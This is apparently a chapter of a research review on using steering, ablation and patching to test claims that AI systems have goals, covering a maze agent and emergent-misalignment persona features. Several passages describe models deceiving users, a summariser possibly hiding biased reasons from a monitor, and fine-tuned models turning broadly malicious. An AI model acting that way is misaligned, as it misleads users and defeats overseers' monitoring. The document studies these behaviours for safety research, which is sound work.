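In *Many Are My Names*, a study of how Gemma-3-4B represents its default character and the roles users assign to it, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) defend their preference for steering over ablation, even though they know that steering takes the model outside its natural range. An SAE often splits one concept across several features (they assume two or three), so ablating one leaves others that still represent the concept. The model can also recover the same information from other tokens. In a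 preliminary check, ablating a single feature rarely changed a behaviour they knew was connected with it. Steering adds a signal, so redundant copies of the information cannot mask its effect. Steering in both directions also shows what a feature suppresses.

Their criticism of single ablations is sound, and Che and Li's own results support it. Removing the refusal direction at one place lowered refusals by 6 points, and removing it everywhere lowered them by 45. Redundancy may also explain part of the weak result for the unknown-entity feature. The direction Che and Li computed without the SAE should include whatever several features share between them. In Gemma, that direction scored 0.27 for installation and 0.61 for removal, while the single feature scored 0.12 and 0.07.

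But this shows only that a failed ablation is poor evidence that the model doesn't use a feature. Successful steering doesn't establish that the model does use it, because a direction with no natural role can also produce a consistent effect. Danilov and colleagues found this in their own experiment. They steered at twice each feature's highest recorded activation, then tried 50 random directions at each of three layers, scaled to match. At the three layers, 72%, 60% and 40% of the random directions passed the same test of having a consistent effect on the text. The content of a steering effect can still be informative. It distinguished the real features here, since most of the random effects had no coherent theme and none reproduced the effects that mattered most to the study's argument.

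They describe their steering as off-distribution and their choice of strength as a convention, and interpret only the direction and consistency of an effect. They also warn readers not to treat their best-supported features as necessary or sufficient. In a second experiment, they steered at a quarter to a half of the typical peak activation, and the features still moved the model's internal state in the expected direction, which partly answers the objection about size. But steering can also be unnatural in where it is applied. One of their main features is normally active on only 1–3% of tokens, and their main steering procedure adds it at every token.

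Installation has the same advantage that Danilov and colleagues claim for steering, because it also adds a signal that spare copies can't mask. The Llama direction scored 0.89 on installation even though removing it did almost nothing. If a concept might be split over many features or tokens, the researcher can install natural values for the whole group, as Che and Li did for the agreement features. Steering is still a fast way to find candidate features and describe what they can do, but showing that the model uses one of them at its ordinary values requires a further experiment.

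### Models that correct themselves under steering

Steering can also fail for reasons that have little to do with the direction itself. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked models to explain ordinary topics while steering them towards an unrelated concept at every generated token. In one example, they asked Llama-3.3-70B about probability while steering it towards body positions. The model began to write about standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly relevant explanation while the steering was still on.

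Llama-3.3-70B restarted and improved its answer in 3.8% of 4,877 steered responses. Four smaller models did so less than 1% of the time, and no model restarted in any of the 7,892 responses without steering. The count misses any recovery that happened without an explicit restart. The rate also depended on steering strength, because weak steering left nothing to correct and strong steering produced incoherent text.

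Reading off-topic text is enough to make the model restart, so the steered model's restarts don't show that it detects the interference with its activations. In a control experiment, McKenzie and colleagues gave the unsteered model the beginning of an off-topic answer as if it had written it. It restarted in 7.0–13.5% of cases, and about 95% of its corrections succeeded. The steered model restarted in 2–3% of cases in the matched comparison, and about 50% of its corrections succeeded, so steering seems to make correction harder.

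It is harder to explain why the model then stays on topic. Under continued steering, its text scored 8.7 out of 100 for relevance with no on-topic text before it, 30.4 after an ordinary on-topic passage and 54.5 after its own correction. Recent on-topic text accounts for about half of the improvement. The rest could come from the wording of the correction or from internal processes that resist the steering. When McKenzie and colleagues set 26 features associated with self-correction to zero, successful restarts fell from 3.8% to 2.8%, while ablating random features did not reduce them. The 26 features therefore contribute to self-correction, but most restarts still occurred without them.

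The same steering intervention can have a large effect on the first sentences a model writes and a small effect on the finished answer.

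## Which claim a goal attribution needs

Steering can change what a system does without showing what goal it had before. Whether any intervention can show that depends on what "the system has goal G" means. Some philosophers treat a goal as a pattern in behaviour, and others treat it as an internal state that directs behaviour. Ablation and patching results bear differently on whether a system has a goal in each of these senses.

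### Goals as patterns in behaviour

In *True Believers* (1981), the philosopher Daniel Dennett describes a method of prediction called the intentional stance. The observer treats a system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predicts that it will act to get what it wants. Dennett holds that if this method reliably predicts a system's behaviour, the system really does have beliefs and desires. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) calls the general position interpretationism. Roughly, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them and is rational explains its behaviour well.

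Dennett's view limits which objects count as having goals. A lectern behaves as if it wanted to stay where it is, but Dennett excludes it because attributing that goal gives us no predictive power that we didn't already have. He also denies that the view makes goals subjective, because whether the stance would succeed is a matter of fact, even though an observer is free not to take it.

Schwitzgebel (2012), in *A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes*, defends the related view that to want or value something is mainly to be disposed to act, feel and think in the ways people regard as characteristic of wanting or valuing it. He imagines a woman, Andi, whose brain stores a sentence meaning "giraffes are born six feet tall", but who would guess three feet if asked and would be surprised to hear the true figure. He says she doesn't believe the sentence. He also imagines aliens who trade gold for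 molybdenum, plan ways to get more of it and enjoy succeeding. He argues that they value molybdenum over gold, even if they are made of balsa wood.

On either view, internal evidence is indirect. A patching experiment might help predict what a system will do in untested situations, but finding a "goal state" doesn't justify the attribution if the matching behaviour is missing, and failing to find one doesn't refute it. Dennett thinks rich behaviour does constrain what is inside. A simple thermostat could control a water tank as well as it controls a room, whereas a device that detects shivering occupants and compares fuel suppliers would suit few jobs other than heating a room. This constraint applies to the system's whole organisation, so a researcher can't use it to choose which component to ablate.

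### Goals as internal states

Safety researchers often want more than a behavioural pattern. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that behavioural success becomes a weaker sign of alignment as systems become more capable. Examining internal states might reveal a wrong objective before it shows in behaviour.

Schwitzgebel, who opposes the representational view of desire, summarises it with the metaphor of a "Desire Box". On this view, to desire something is to have a representation of it stored in the box, which stands for the role the representation plays in the system. Both the representation and the role are necessary. An agent could represent a cheese's location without desiring the cheese, either to avoid it or only because the agent maps everything in the room.

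*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) gives three conditions for a pattern of activations to represent a property. The activations must carry information about the property, the model must use that information for its task, and the activations must be able to misrepresent the property. *Representation in large language models* (2025) accepts versions of the first two conditions but treats the third as unnecessary in a test for representation. A state that meets all three may still not be a desire. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) points out that a language model could satisfy the usual requirements on content but behave in too disorganised a way to have beliefs and desires.

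Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that researchers should expect to find such states. Different systems, and even different parts of one system, may implement the same goal in different ways. They cite research on mice whose neurons tracked progress through a task, which suggests that an animal can reach a goal without representing the goal itself. They also trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two tasks, and found that a classifier trained to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned did no better than chance.

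That experiment is a problem for anyone who hopes to read goals from the weights of arbitrary networks. It is a weaker objection to intervening on a single trained system, because the intervention doesn't require other systems to use the same code. The findings in mice are a stronger objection, because a researcher who looks only for a stored representation of the outcome could miss a state that directs behaviour by tracking progress.

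### The claims and their tests

The internal reading combines several claims that can be true or false separately. In the table, Z is the internal state in question.

| Claim | Meaning | Test | Result that is not enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Z tracks G | Predict the target from Z on new inputs where the target varies independently of its usual surroundings | A prediction that works only when the target is in its usual place |
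| Sufficiency | Changing Z's content redirects behaviour to the new target | Write in natural values of Z for other targets, in many contexts | A strong push that produces the behaviour in one setting |
| Use | The system's behaviour ordinarily depends on Z | Remove Z, or disrupt it upstream and restore it | Successful redirection alone |
| Completeness | Nothing else directs the same behaviour | Noise all the identified states together and check that other abilities survive | A large effect from one state |
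| Absence | The system does not have G | Test many situations where G would change the behaviour, and edit possible backups together | An ablation with no effect |
| Elimination | Editing Z has removed G | Repeat the behavioural tests after the edit, giving the system time and means to recover | An immediate drop in the behaviour |

Association is the weakest claim because information can be present without having any effect. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rat looking for food in a maze. The rat's brain may carry detailed information about the texture of the walls, which is useless for finding food but useful for climbing out. Information can even be relevant to the goal and easy for later stages to read, yet have no effect on behaviour. The inputs also need to separate G from whatever normally accompanies it. If the food is always in the same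 corner, a state that tracks the corner will look like one that tracks the food.

The sufficiency test changes the content of the state rather than just switching it on, because a state that only switches a behaviour on could be a trigger. If a researcher writes in the value for a different target and the system goes there from any starting point, by any available route, then the state specifies a destination. The values written in should be ones that occur naturally in the system. Even then, the effect may pass through dormant or parallel pathways, as Lin and Liu (2026) note in *Position*.

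A state may be able to redirect a system that doesn't normally use it, so the claim that the system uses the state has to be made separately. Removing the state tests that claim directly, but Che and Li's downstream rescue is the better test if a duplicate of the state might hide the effect of removing it.

A list of states is complete if it includes every state that directs the behaviour. Perception and movement are also necessary for reaching a target, but they don't choose it, so they aren't alternatives to Z. If the behaviour survives after a researcher noises every state on the list, the list is missing a state. If the behaviour disappears, the researcher should check that the system can still see, move and pursue other targets, because the edit may have broken the system.

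An ablation with no effect doesn't show that a goal is absent. Lin and Liu explain that a null result may reflect a distributed representation. It could also reflect a backup mechanism, or a goal that affects behaviour only in situations outside the test. Behavioural tests can put an upper bound on how strongly an undetected goal affects behaviour. If a system with G would act on it in at least 5% of the test situations, the chance of seeing no sign of it in 100 independent tests is at most 0.95<sup>100</sup>, or about 0.6%. This calculation doesn't apply if the system acts on G only when it is not being tested.

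Showing that an edit has eliminated a goal is harder than showing that it has removed a behaviour. Other components may compensate, and a model may recover by reasoning in writing, as Gemma-4 did after researchers disabled its relational heads. Evidence of elimination has to come from how the edited system behaves over time, including in situations that the researcher did not use to choose the edit.

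A claim that Z directs the system towards G needs association, sufficiency and use. It doesn't need completeness, or for Z to be necessary by itself, because a system can have two states that direct the same behaviour. A claim to have found the whole mechanism needs completeness, and a claim to have made the system safe by editing Z needs elimination. Similarly, *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (2024) argues that few neuroscience studies provide evidence for every relation that makes up a representation, and that strong evidence comes only from combining studies.

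### A maze agent

We use an invented maze agent here, rather than an existing trained one, because we can specify its mechanism in advance and see which experiments reveal it. Its mazes contain a piece of cheese, a bell and a key. A signal can direct it to fetch a particular object, and without a signal it goes to the cheese.

Everything the agent sees passes through one visual channel, which it uses to build a map of the walls and objects. Two other channels, A and B, each hold the square the agent is heading for. They take this square from the map at the start of a run and again whenever the target moves. The agent follows the channel that changed most recently and ignores an empty one. If both are empty, it wanders.

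Every number in the table is invented, and each condition covers 100 mazes.

| Edit | Situation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | Target is the cheese, bell or key | Reaches it in 96, 95 and 94 mazes |
| Ablate the visual channel | Target is the cheese, bell or key | Reaches it in 8, 7 and 9 |
| Add direction *d* | Bell signal on, cheese in its usual corner | Reaches the cheese in 90 |
| Add direction *d* | Bell signal on, cheese elsewhere | Reaches the corner in 91 and the cheese in 6 |
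| Add direction *d* | Bell signal on, corner reachable only by a detour | Reaches the corner in 11 |
| Empty A | No signal | Reaches the cheese in 96 |
| Empty B | No signal | Reaches the cheese in 95 |
| Empty A and B | No signal | Reaches the cheese in 8 |
| Write another square into A | No signal | Reaches that square in 92 and the cheese in 5 |
| Write another square into B | No signal | Reaches that square in 91 and the cheese in 6 |
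| Delete the cheese from the map | No signal | Reaches the cheese in 8 |
| Delete the cheese from the map, then write its square into A | No signal | Reaches the cheese in 94 |

Ablating the visual channel almost ends the agent's success with the cheese, so the channel is necessary for that success. Success with the bell and the key falls just as far, because the agent needs to see to fetch anything. The ablation therefore doesn't show which object the agent was trying to fetch, though a researcher who tested only the cheese might conclude that the channel contains the cheese goal.

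The direction *d* is the agent's average activation in cheese runs minus its average in bell runs. The cheese usually lies in the top right corner, so cheese runs contain more moves up and to the right, and *d* reflects that difference. When the agent is supposed to fetch the bell, adding *d* sends it to the cheese in 90 of 100 mazes. This isn't strong evidence of a cheese goal, because the agent still goes to the corner when the cheese is elsewhere. The corner isn't its goal either, since it rarely gets there if it first has to move away. The direction pushes the agent up and to the right, which is sufficient for reaching the cheese in one kind of maze.

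Emptying channel A has no effect and emptying B has almost none, so neither is individually necessary, and both would look irrelevant if tested only one at a time. Emptying both reduces success to the level of wandering, so they are jointly necessary. Writing a different square into either channel sends the agent to that square, even though the other channel still holds the cheese's location.

To show that the agent uses A, the researcher deletes the cheese from the map, which leaves both channels empty. Restoring A alone raises success from 8 to 94, out of a possible 96, for a rescue score of 86/88, or 0.98. This result alone would not rule out that A is a backup the agent reads only when B is empty. The rewriting experiment does rule this out, because rewriting A redirected the agent while B was intact.

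Unedited runs can also provide some evidence. Suppose that in three of the four mazes where the unedited agent missed the cheese, the channels held the wrong square and the agent went there. These errors would be misrepresentations, and would suggest that the agent follows the channels even when they are wrong. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes an analogous case, in which a network treats two different inputs as the same and gives the wrong label, and the misrepresentation helps explain the error.

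The result could be different if the agent averaged the squares in A and B. Rewriting one would then send the agent to a point between the old target and the new one, so a failed rewrite of one channel would not show that the channel is irrelevant. The researcher would have to rewrite both together.

The target channels hold a destination, and the agent's map holds beliefs about where things are. Editing either can send the agent to the wrong square, but the effects differ. Moving the cheese on the map would make the agent look for it where there is none, but this edit has no effect when the signal calls for the bell. Writing a square into a target channel redirects the agent whichever object it is fetching, and leaves the map correct. Reaching the cheese is the agent's goal because, without a signal, the channels take their content from the cheese's entry on the map, so the destination changes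 when the researcher moves the cheese.

### Two arguments that fail

Claims about goals often rest on an argument that skips several of these steps. The steering argument runs as follows.

1. Adding direction *d* makes the model do B.
2. B is what a system pursuing G would do in the tested situations.
3. If adding *d* makes the model do B, then *d* represents G and directs the model's ordinary behaviour.
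4. A model whose ordinary behaviour is directed by a representation of G has the goal G.
5. So the model has the goal G.

Premise 3 is false. In the maze, adding *d* made the model act exactly as an agent seeking cheese would, but *d* represented neither cheese nor its location. The premise would still be false if *d* had represented the goal correctly, since the model might never use *d* without the intervention. Premise 4 only states the representational view, and someone who rejects that view has no reason to make the argument.

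The second problem is more likely with language models because they can act out goals they would not otherwise pursue. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) discusses a test in which the prompt tells a model that it is a secret service agent with a security breach to hide. When the president asks about the breach, Gemini 2.5 Pro denies it, but narrates its posture and tone of voice as a novelist would. Smith and colleagues think the model probably took the prompt as a request for fiction. If a prompt can produce the behaviour of a character with a goal, a steering vector presumably can too. Even if such a vector accurately represented the character's goal, this would show only that the model can play the part.

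The ablation argument is similar.

1. Ablating component C ends behaviour B.
2. B was directed at G.
3. If ablating C ends behaviour directed at G, then C was the state that directed it there.
4. So C was the goal.

The third premise fails here too. Ablating the visual channel ended the agent's pursuit of cheese, but the channel was not what made it pursue cheese. Ablating any component that the behaviour depends on would have the same effect, including the one that moves the agent's legs. Testing whether the ablation also stops the agent from pursuing other targets would expose the error here, although a component needed only for pursuing cheese might still be a cheese detector and not a goal.

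The second premise also needs separate evidence. An ablation can show that a behaviour depends on C, but not that the behaviour was directed at G. If the agent had merely learned to walk to the corner, the same ablation would also have stopped it from reaching the cheese there.

Adding the missing evidence can repair both arguments. For the steering argument, the researcher would have to show that natural changes to the state redirect the model to whichever target the new state specifies, and that the model uses the state when it isn't being steered. The ablation argument would need the same evidence about C. The original results would then contribute little beyond identifying a candidate, and the later experiments would support the claim about a goal.

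### Why goals are underdetermined

Smith and colleagues start from what they call the intentional triad of beliefs, desires and actions. Knowing two of the three often lets an observer infer the third. Most animals want to feed, flee, fight or mate, so we can usually guess an animal's desires and infer something about its beliefs from what it does. We know much less about what a language model wants, if it wants anything, and its beliefs are also uncertain because they change readily with the prompt. Smith and colleagues conclude that attributions to language models are often "very underdetermined".

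In one example from Smith and colleagues, a user asks Gemma 3 27B a multiple-choice question, says that the right answer will help with a weapon, and asks for a single letter. Gemma often gives a wrong letter and then explains that it did so to disrupt the user's plan. Three attributions fit this text. Gemma might want to deceive the user, although a competent deceiver would not add the explanation. Smith and colleagues think it more likely that Gemma tends both to refuse and to follow formatting instructions, and that the wrong letter is a compromise between the two. They also allow that Gemma may "want" to deceive but be unable to suppress the disclaimer.

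It can also be unclear whether a model has a goal at all. Smith and colleagues describe a model trained to summarise loan applications. The reward favoured certain nationalities, and a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model began to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically. It could be planning to hide its reasons from the monitor, or it could just have acquired a habit of writing harshly about some applicants.

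An ablation that made the summaries neutral again would fit either explanation. A more informative experiment would find a state that tracks whether a monitor is present, change its content to "no monitor" and see whether the model starts to mention nationality. If the behaviour is a habit, that edit should not change it. Smith and colleagues recommend the behavioural equivalent of varying the circumstances to see whether the behaviour adapts. They give the simpler example of a dog that whines at the door because this gets it into the garden. If the dog keeps whining when its owner is plainly sceptical, it has probably learned a routine and isn't trying to make the owner believe something.

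Interventions can reduce the underdetermination in this way only if the researcher can tell beliefs and goals apart inside the system. In the maze agent, the map and the target channels were separate, and each responded differently when the signal changed. If the agent had only one location state, and rewriting it made the agent turn round, the researcher could say either that the agent now wanted to go somewhere else or that it now believed the cheese was somewhere else. Watching what the agent does on arrival might help, since an agent that wants cheese should resume its search when it finds none.

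Some ambiguity will remain however many experiments the researcher runs. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a mouse that learns to search for cheese but is aware only of searching for something yellow. If an agent's training mazes contained no yellow object except cheese, every experiment in the table could give the same result whether its goal was cheese or yellowness. A maze with a yellow sponge would distinguish those two goals, but not cheese from food, or this piece of cheese from any piece. In a human example from Smith and colleagues, someone who has forgotten a keycard says it is at home, but there may be no fact about whether they believe it is on the bed, in the bedroom or in a coat pocket.

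Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that any measure describes how well a chosen model fits the system. One of their arguments is that in a maze without cheese, every path is equally good for getting cheese, so random wandering counts as optimal. This shows that such a maze is a bad test, and researchers can use mazes with cheese. Their cases about granularity are more persuasive, but these limit how precisely we can describe a goal and don't make all descriptions equally good. Dennett allows that two interpretations of a system may fit about equally well, with no fact about which is right, but he still considers it an objective fact that both fit better than the alternatives. A goal claim is therefore clearer if it names the alternatives it excludes. For example, "the agent seeks the cheese and not the corner" gives researchers a definite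 test, instead of the open-ended list of tests for "the agent wants cheese."

The behavioural reading can also be true when the internal reading is false. Smith and colleagues give the example of chess programs that choose moves by searching through possible continuations. Such a program may often play discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another, and an opponent can play better by expecting them. Yet the program need not contain anything that represents a discovered attack, because each one may arise separately from the search. On Dennett's view, a language model could have a goal in this way, with no single component representing it. Ablating components one at a time might then reveal no sign of the goal, even though the pattern in the behaviour was real.

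### Stating the assumptions

The same result can support different claims under different assumptions, so Lin and Liu propose that researchers state their assumptions. Under their proposal, researchers should say in the abstract whether they are making a causal claim and, if so, which method is supposed to support it. In the main text, they should list the method's assumptions, test at least one or say what would count against it, and explain how the conclusion would change if one failed. Lin and Liu take the idea from econometrics, where researchers are used to arguing about whether such assumptions hold.

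Lin and Liu's evidence that papers don't already do this comes from a small audit. None of the ten papers they coded had a dedicated section on identification assumptions, the conditions under which a causal claim follows from the data. Two coders also found none in a second sample of 30 papers, but they had only abstracts and basic details, which wouldn't be expected to show such a section. The coders disagreed considerably about which papers had partly disclosed their assumptions. Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately and don't claim to estimate how common the problem is.

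For the maze agent, the causal claim would be that channels A and B direct the agent to the cheese. This assumes that the squares the researcher writes into the channels are values they normally take, that rewriting the channels does not activate an otherwise unused mechanism that leads the agent to the same square, and that reaching a square is a fair measure of pursuing it. The researcher could test the last assumption by blocking the shortest path and checking whether the agent finds another. If it does not, the result would still show that the channels influence where the agent goes, but it would no longer justify the word "goal".

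## Published goal claims checked against the standard

Researchers have run versions of the invented maze experiments on real systems, starting with a network that looks for cheese.

### A network that looks for cheese

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies a 3.5-million-parameter network that takes an image of a maze as input and picks the next move. The network was trained to reach cheese that was always in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. When the cheese can be anywhere, the network sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top-right corner. Heading for the corner is an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which a system competently pursues an outcome its designers did not intend.

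Mini and colleagues first looked only at the network's behaviour. In about 5,000 mazes with a fork where the network had to choose between the cheese and the top-right corner, it reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. Three distances in the maze predicted its choice with 82.4% accuracy. For example, the network was more likely to go for cheese close to the fork. Mini and colleagues conclude that it pursues several goals and that the maze affects which one it pursues.

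They then examined a layer of the network with 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid that roughly lines up with the maze. By eye, they picked out 11 channels that are active where the cheese is. They tested these channels by replacing their activations with those from another maze. When the cheese was elsewhere in the other maze, the network's preferred move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes. When it was in the same place, the move changed in 11%.

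The 11% comes from something other than the cheese's location, and that share is larger on a finer measure. Averaged over every square in 30 mazes, activations from a maze with the cheese in a random place shifted the action probabilities by 1.26%, and activations from one with the cheese in the same place shifted them by 0.88%. About 70% of the effect therefore remained when the cheese hadn't moved. For 11 randomly chosen channels, the figures were 0.54% and 0.60%, so the location made no visible difference. Mini and colleagues admit that the result is weaker than their hypothesis predicts, and point out that an average over all squares can't distinguish many small changes from a few decisive ones.

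Next, the researchers edited the channels by hand. Setting one activation in channel 55 to +5.5, a strength they had tuned on a single maze, often drew the network to the matching part of the maze and past the real cheese. To measure this, they removed the cheese, aimed the edit at each square in turn, and calculated the geometric mean of the move probabilities along the direct path to it. In 13 × 13 mazes, the average was 0.647 for channel 55 alone and 0.695 for all 11 channels. These are per-move probabilities, so a score of 0.695 on a ten-move path means a 2.6% chance of walking straight to the square, although the network could still get there after a pause or a detour.

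Real cheese on the square attracted the network more strongly than either edit, and squares far from the path to the top-right corner were the hardest to steer the network toward. Mini and colleagues infer that the network has other cheese-tracking circuits. That is plausible, but a hand-written value might also work less well because it is unnatural.

They also steered the whole layer. They made a "cheese vector" by running the network at the start of a maze with and without cheese, then subtracting the second activation from the first. In 100 mazes, subtracting this vector made moves towards the cheese much less likely, but adding it had no effect. A "top-right vector" was the activation for a maze altered to have a reachable top-right corner, minus the activation for the original maze. Adding this vector drew the network to the corner, but subtracting it did not keep the network away.

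The arithmetic probably explains much of this. At the starting square, subtracting the cheese vector from the activation with cheese gives exactly the activation without cheese, so the edit has the same effect as removing the cheese from the maze. Adding the top-right vector likewise gives the activation for the altered maze. So at the start, both edits that worked produce activations the network also reaches without editing, and both that failed push it further from such activations. To test sufficiency, the researcher would have to add the cheese vector to a maze without cheese, rather than to one that already has it.

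Mini and colleagues call the 11 channels goal representations. Their experiments support the claim that the network uses the channels to locate the cheese, but the channels look more like the cheese's entry on the invented agent's map than like its target channel. Activations taken from a maze with the cheese far from the corner tended to have little effect on where the network went, just as real cheese there tends to have little effect. A value written at a square in a target channel should have sent the network to that square anyway. Some later part of the network must determine whether it goes to the cheese or the corner, and none of the edits isolated that part.

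### Plans in Sokoban

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets, and one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that learned the game by trial and error, with no built-in model of how boxes move. They trained linear classifiers, called probes, on the network's internal state to predict, for each square, from which direction, if any, the agent would next step onto it and in which direction, if any, it would next push a box off it. Together, the predictions for the whole board look like a plan.

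To test whether the agent follows the plan, the researchers built 400 levels with a short and a long route, 200 where the agent walks the route and 200 where it pushes a box along it. The unedited agent takes the short route. The researchers added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares on the short route, and the vector for the correct direction to the first square of the long one. An edit counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. The control used random vectors of similar length.

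| Layer edited | Long walk, probe vectors | Long walk, random vectors | Long push, probe vectors | Long push, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors did surprisingly well, and some did much better than others. For walking in layer 3, the five random trials averaged 27.8% with a standard deviation of 37.9 points, so at least one must have succeeded in more than two thirds of the levels. Random vectors probably did well because these levels offer only two routes, so anything that keeps the agent off the short one sends it down the long one. When Bush and colleagues marked the start of the long route without adding "never" to the short one, success fell in both kinds of level, and much further for walking than for pushing. The pushing result in layer 3 is therefore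 the best evidence that the content of the vectors matters.

Another experiment is harder to explain as disruption. In 200 further levels, the agent blocks a corridor it will need later, and it solves none of them without extra time to compute before its first move. The researchers added a vector that marks the corridor entrance as a square the agent will step onto. In layer 2, this edit often let the agent solve the level without the extra time. The corresponding edit for the box did no better there than random vectors.

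All these edits write something into the network. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, added a removal test on a network of the same design. They found that individual channels hold the plan, so reading it doesn't require a probe. A "box right" channel, for example, is active on the squares from which the agent will push a box to the right. They classified 59 of the network's 96 channels as path channels. For the removal test, they set the stored values of chosen channels to zero and let the network recompute them from the observation and the other channels. This removes only the information carried over from earlier steps that the network can't recompute.

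Erasing the 59 path channels lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, and erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. To check whether the difference came only from the number of channels erased, Taufeeque and colleagues also erased 37 randomly chosen path channels, which lowered the share by 41.3%. The plan the network carries from step to step is clearly important. But the comparison with the other 37 channels is less informative than it looks, because eight of them mark targets, boxes or the agent and another eight hold the next move. The network can rebuild most of the information in those 16 channels at every step, so this kind of ablation barely affects it.

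The redirection test ranks the channels differently. Taufeeque and colleagues edited each group of channels on 10,000 recorded moves to make the agent take a different action.

| Channels edited | Share of moves redirected |
|---|---|
| Next move, pooled over the board | 99.7% |
| Next move, at the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Box path | 86.3% |
| Agent path | 53.2% |

The paper attributes the last figure to the many moves on which the agent is pushing a box, when the agent's own path channels have no influence. The next-move channels are almost perfectly sufficient for redirecting the agent, yet they are among the 37 whose erasure did little harm. They score highest because they sit just before the output. Ranking components by how well they redirect the agent would therefore put first the ones that carry the least information about where it is going.

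Together, the two studies provide evidence of association, sufficiency and use for a plan, and neither claims to have found a goal. In the shortcut experiments, successful edits changed only the agent's route, and every box still ended up on a target. To study the goal, a researcher could mark an ordinary square as a target in the channels that represent targets, and check whether the agent pushes a box there by whatever route is open. Even if it did, the edit might only have given the agent a false belief about where the targets are.

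### Features for a bad character

Comparable work on language models has mostly looked for something closer to a character than a goal. Betley and colleagues (2025) found that a model fine-tuned to write insecure code also began giving malicious answers to unrelated questions, which they called emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) looked for the cause inside GPT-4o.

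They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on the model's middle layer and ranked the features by how much more active they became after fine-tuning on bad advice. They steered with the top 1,000, adjusting the strength so that no more than 10% of the answers were incoherent, and kept the ten with the strongest effects. The strongest was a "toxic persona" feature, which is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters and on prompts that use role-play to get around a model's safety training. Adding the feature made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers to a set of 44 questions, as graded by another copy of GPT-4o. Subtracting it from the misaligned models made them less misaligned.

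The paper steers in both directions in both kinds of model, which is more than many studies do. But subtracting a multiple of a feature isn't the same as removing it, because the subtraction can go past zero. Suppose an unrelated feature contributes 3 to a model's tendency to answer maliciously and the toxic persona contributes nothing. Subtracting 4 along the toxic persona would still suppress the malicious answers. The steering results therefore support the word "control" in the paper's title, but they don't show how much of the misalignment the feature causes at the values it takes in the fine-tuned models. Joshi and colleagues call such a vector a "control handle". They would want evidence that it works on other kinds of input and combines properly with the model's other computations before describing it as a variable the model computes with.

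The evidence for association is strong. The change in the feature's activity perfectly separated the study's aligned models from its misaligned ones. The feature's activity also rose substantially when only 5% of the training data was bad, although the resulting models still scored 0% for misalignment, so Wang and colleagues suggest using the feature as an early warning. The same result counts against sufficiency, since a natural increase of that size did not produce the behaviour.

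The toxic persona is also not the whole mechanism. Steering with it increased recommendations of illegal acts but not factual errors, while steering with a feature for sarcasm and satire did produce factual errors. No fine-tuned model's pattern of misbehaviour matched that of any single feature. Wang and colleagues present the persona account as a plausible explanation and say a fuller one may require work on circuits.

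*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) repeated the search in Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. It found a similar feature in Gemma 3 27B, and steering with it made 62% of the coherent answers misaligned, whereas fine-tuning never produced more than 35%. Overall, 20% of the candidate features induced misalignment, with fewer successes in Llama and Qwen. The features that shifted most during fine-tuning were not the ones that steered best. If steering effects measured what the features do in a fine-tuned model, we would expect the two rankings to agree at least roughly. When steering has a much larger effect than the fine-tuning it is meant to explain, it has probably also pushed activations beyond the values that fine-tuning produces.

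### Taking the character away

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, tested both removal and injection in one model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, and concluded that a small set of directions is "necessary and sufficient" for broad misalignment. To find the directions, Nadaf had the model read the same answer after each of two prompts, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other as carefully cautious. Because the answer was identical, the difference in activations should reflect who the model has been told is speaking. The directions from four unrelated subjects, including medicine and code, overlapped 657 times as much as random ones would.

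| Edit | Effect on misaligned answers | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the directions throughout fine-tuning on bad advice | From 27.7% to 0.0% | 27.5% with random directions removed |
| Add them to the model before any fine-tuning | From 0.0% to 45.4% at the highest dose in the planned range | No misalignment with a random vector |
| Remove them from a fine-tuned model while it answers | 36% fewer | Almost no change with random directions |

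The third row tests what a misaligned model uses. The directions account for about a third of the misbehaviour, with an interval of 17% to 52%. The rest may come from other routes, or the edit may have been too weak. Nadaf says the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. "Necessary" in the paper's claim refers to the first row, so it concerns how misalignment forms during training.

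Even that result may have a simpler explanation, because a model that learns nothing from bad examples won't generalise from them either. With the directions removed, a measure of how well the model had learned its narrow training task, giving bad advice, fell from 0.902 to 0.000. Nadaf reports this as a failure of a test specified in advance, but adds that the measure comes from the same alignment ratings as the main result, so the two would tend to move together whatever the cause.

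Nadaf did test whether removing the directions just disturbed the model's ordinary behaviour, since they overlap considerably with a direction that represents its usual assistant character. Removing only the part that doesn't overlap gave the same 0.0%. The random control is weaker, because random directions carry less of the model's activity than these do, and Nadaf did not run a control matched for activity.

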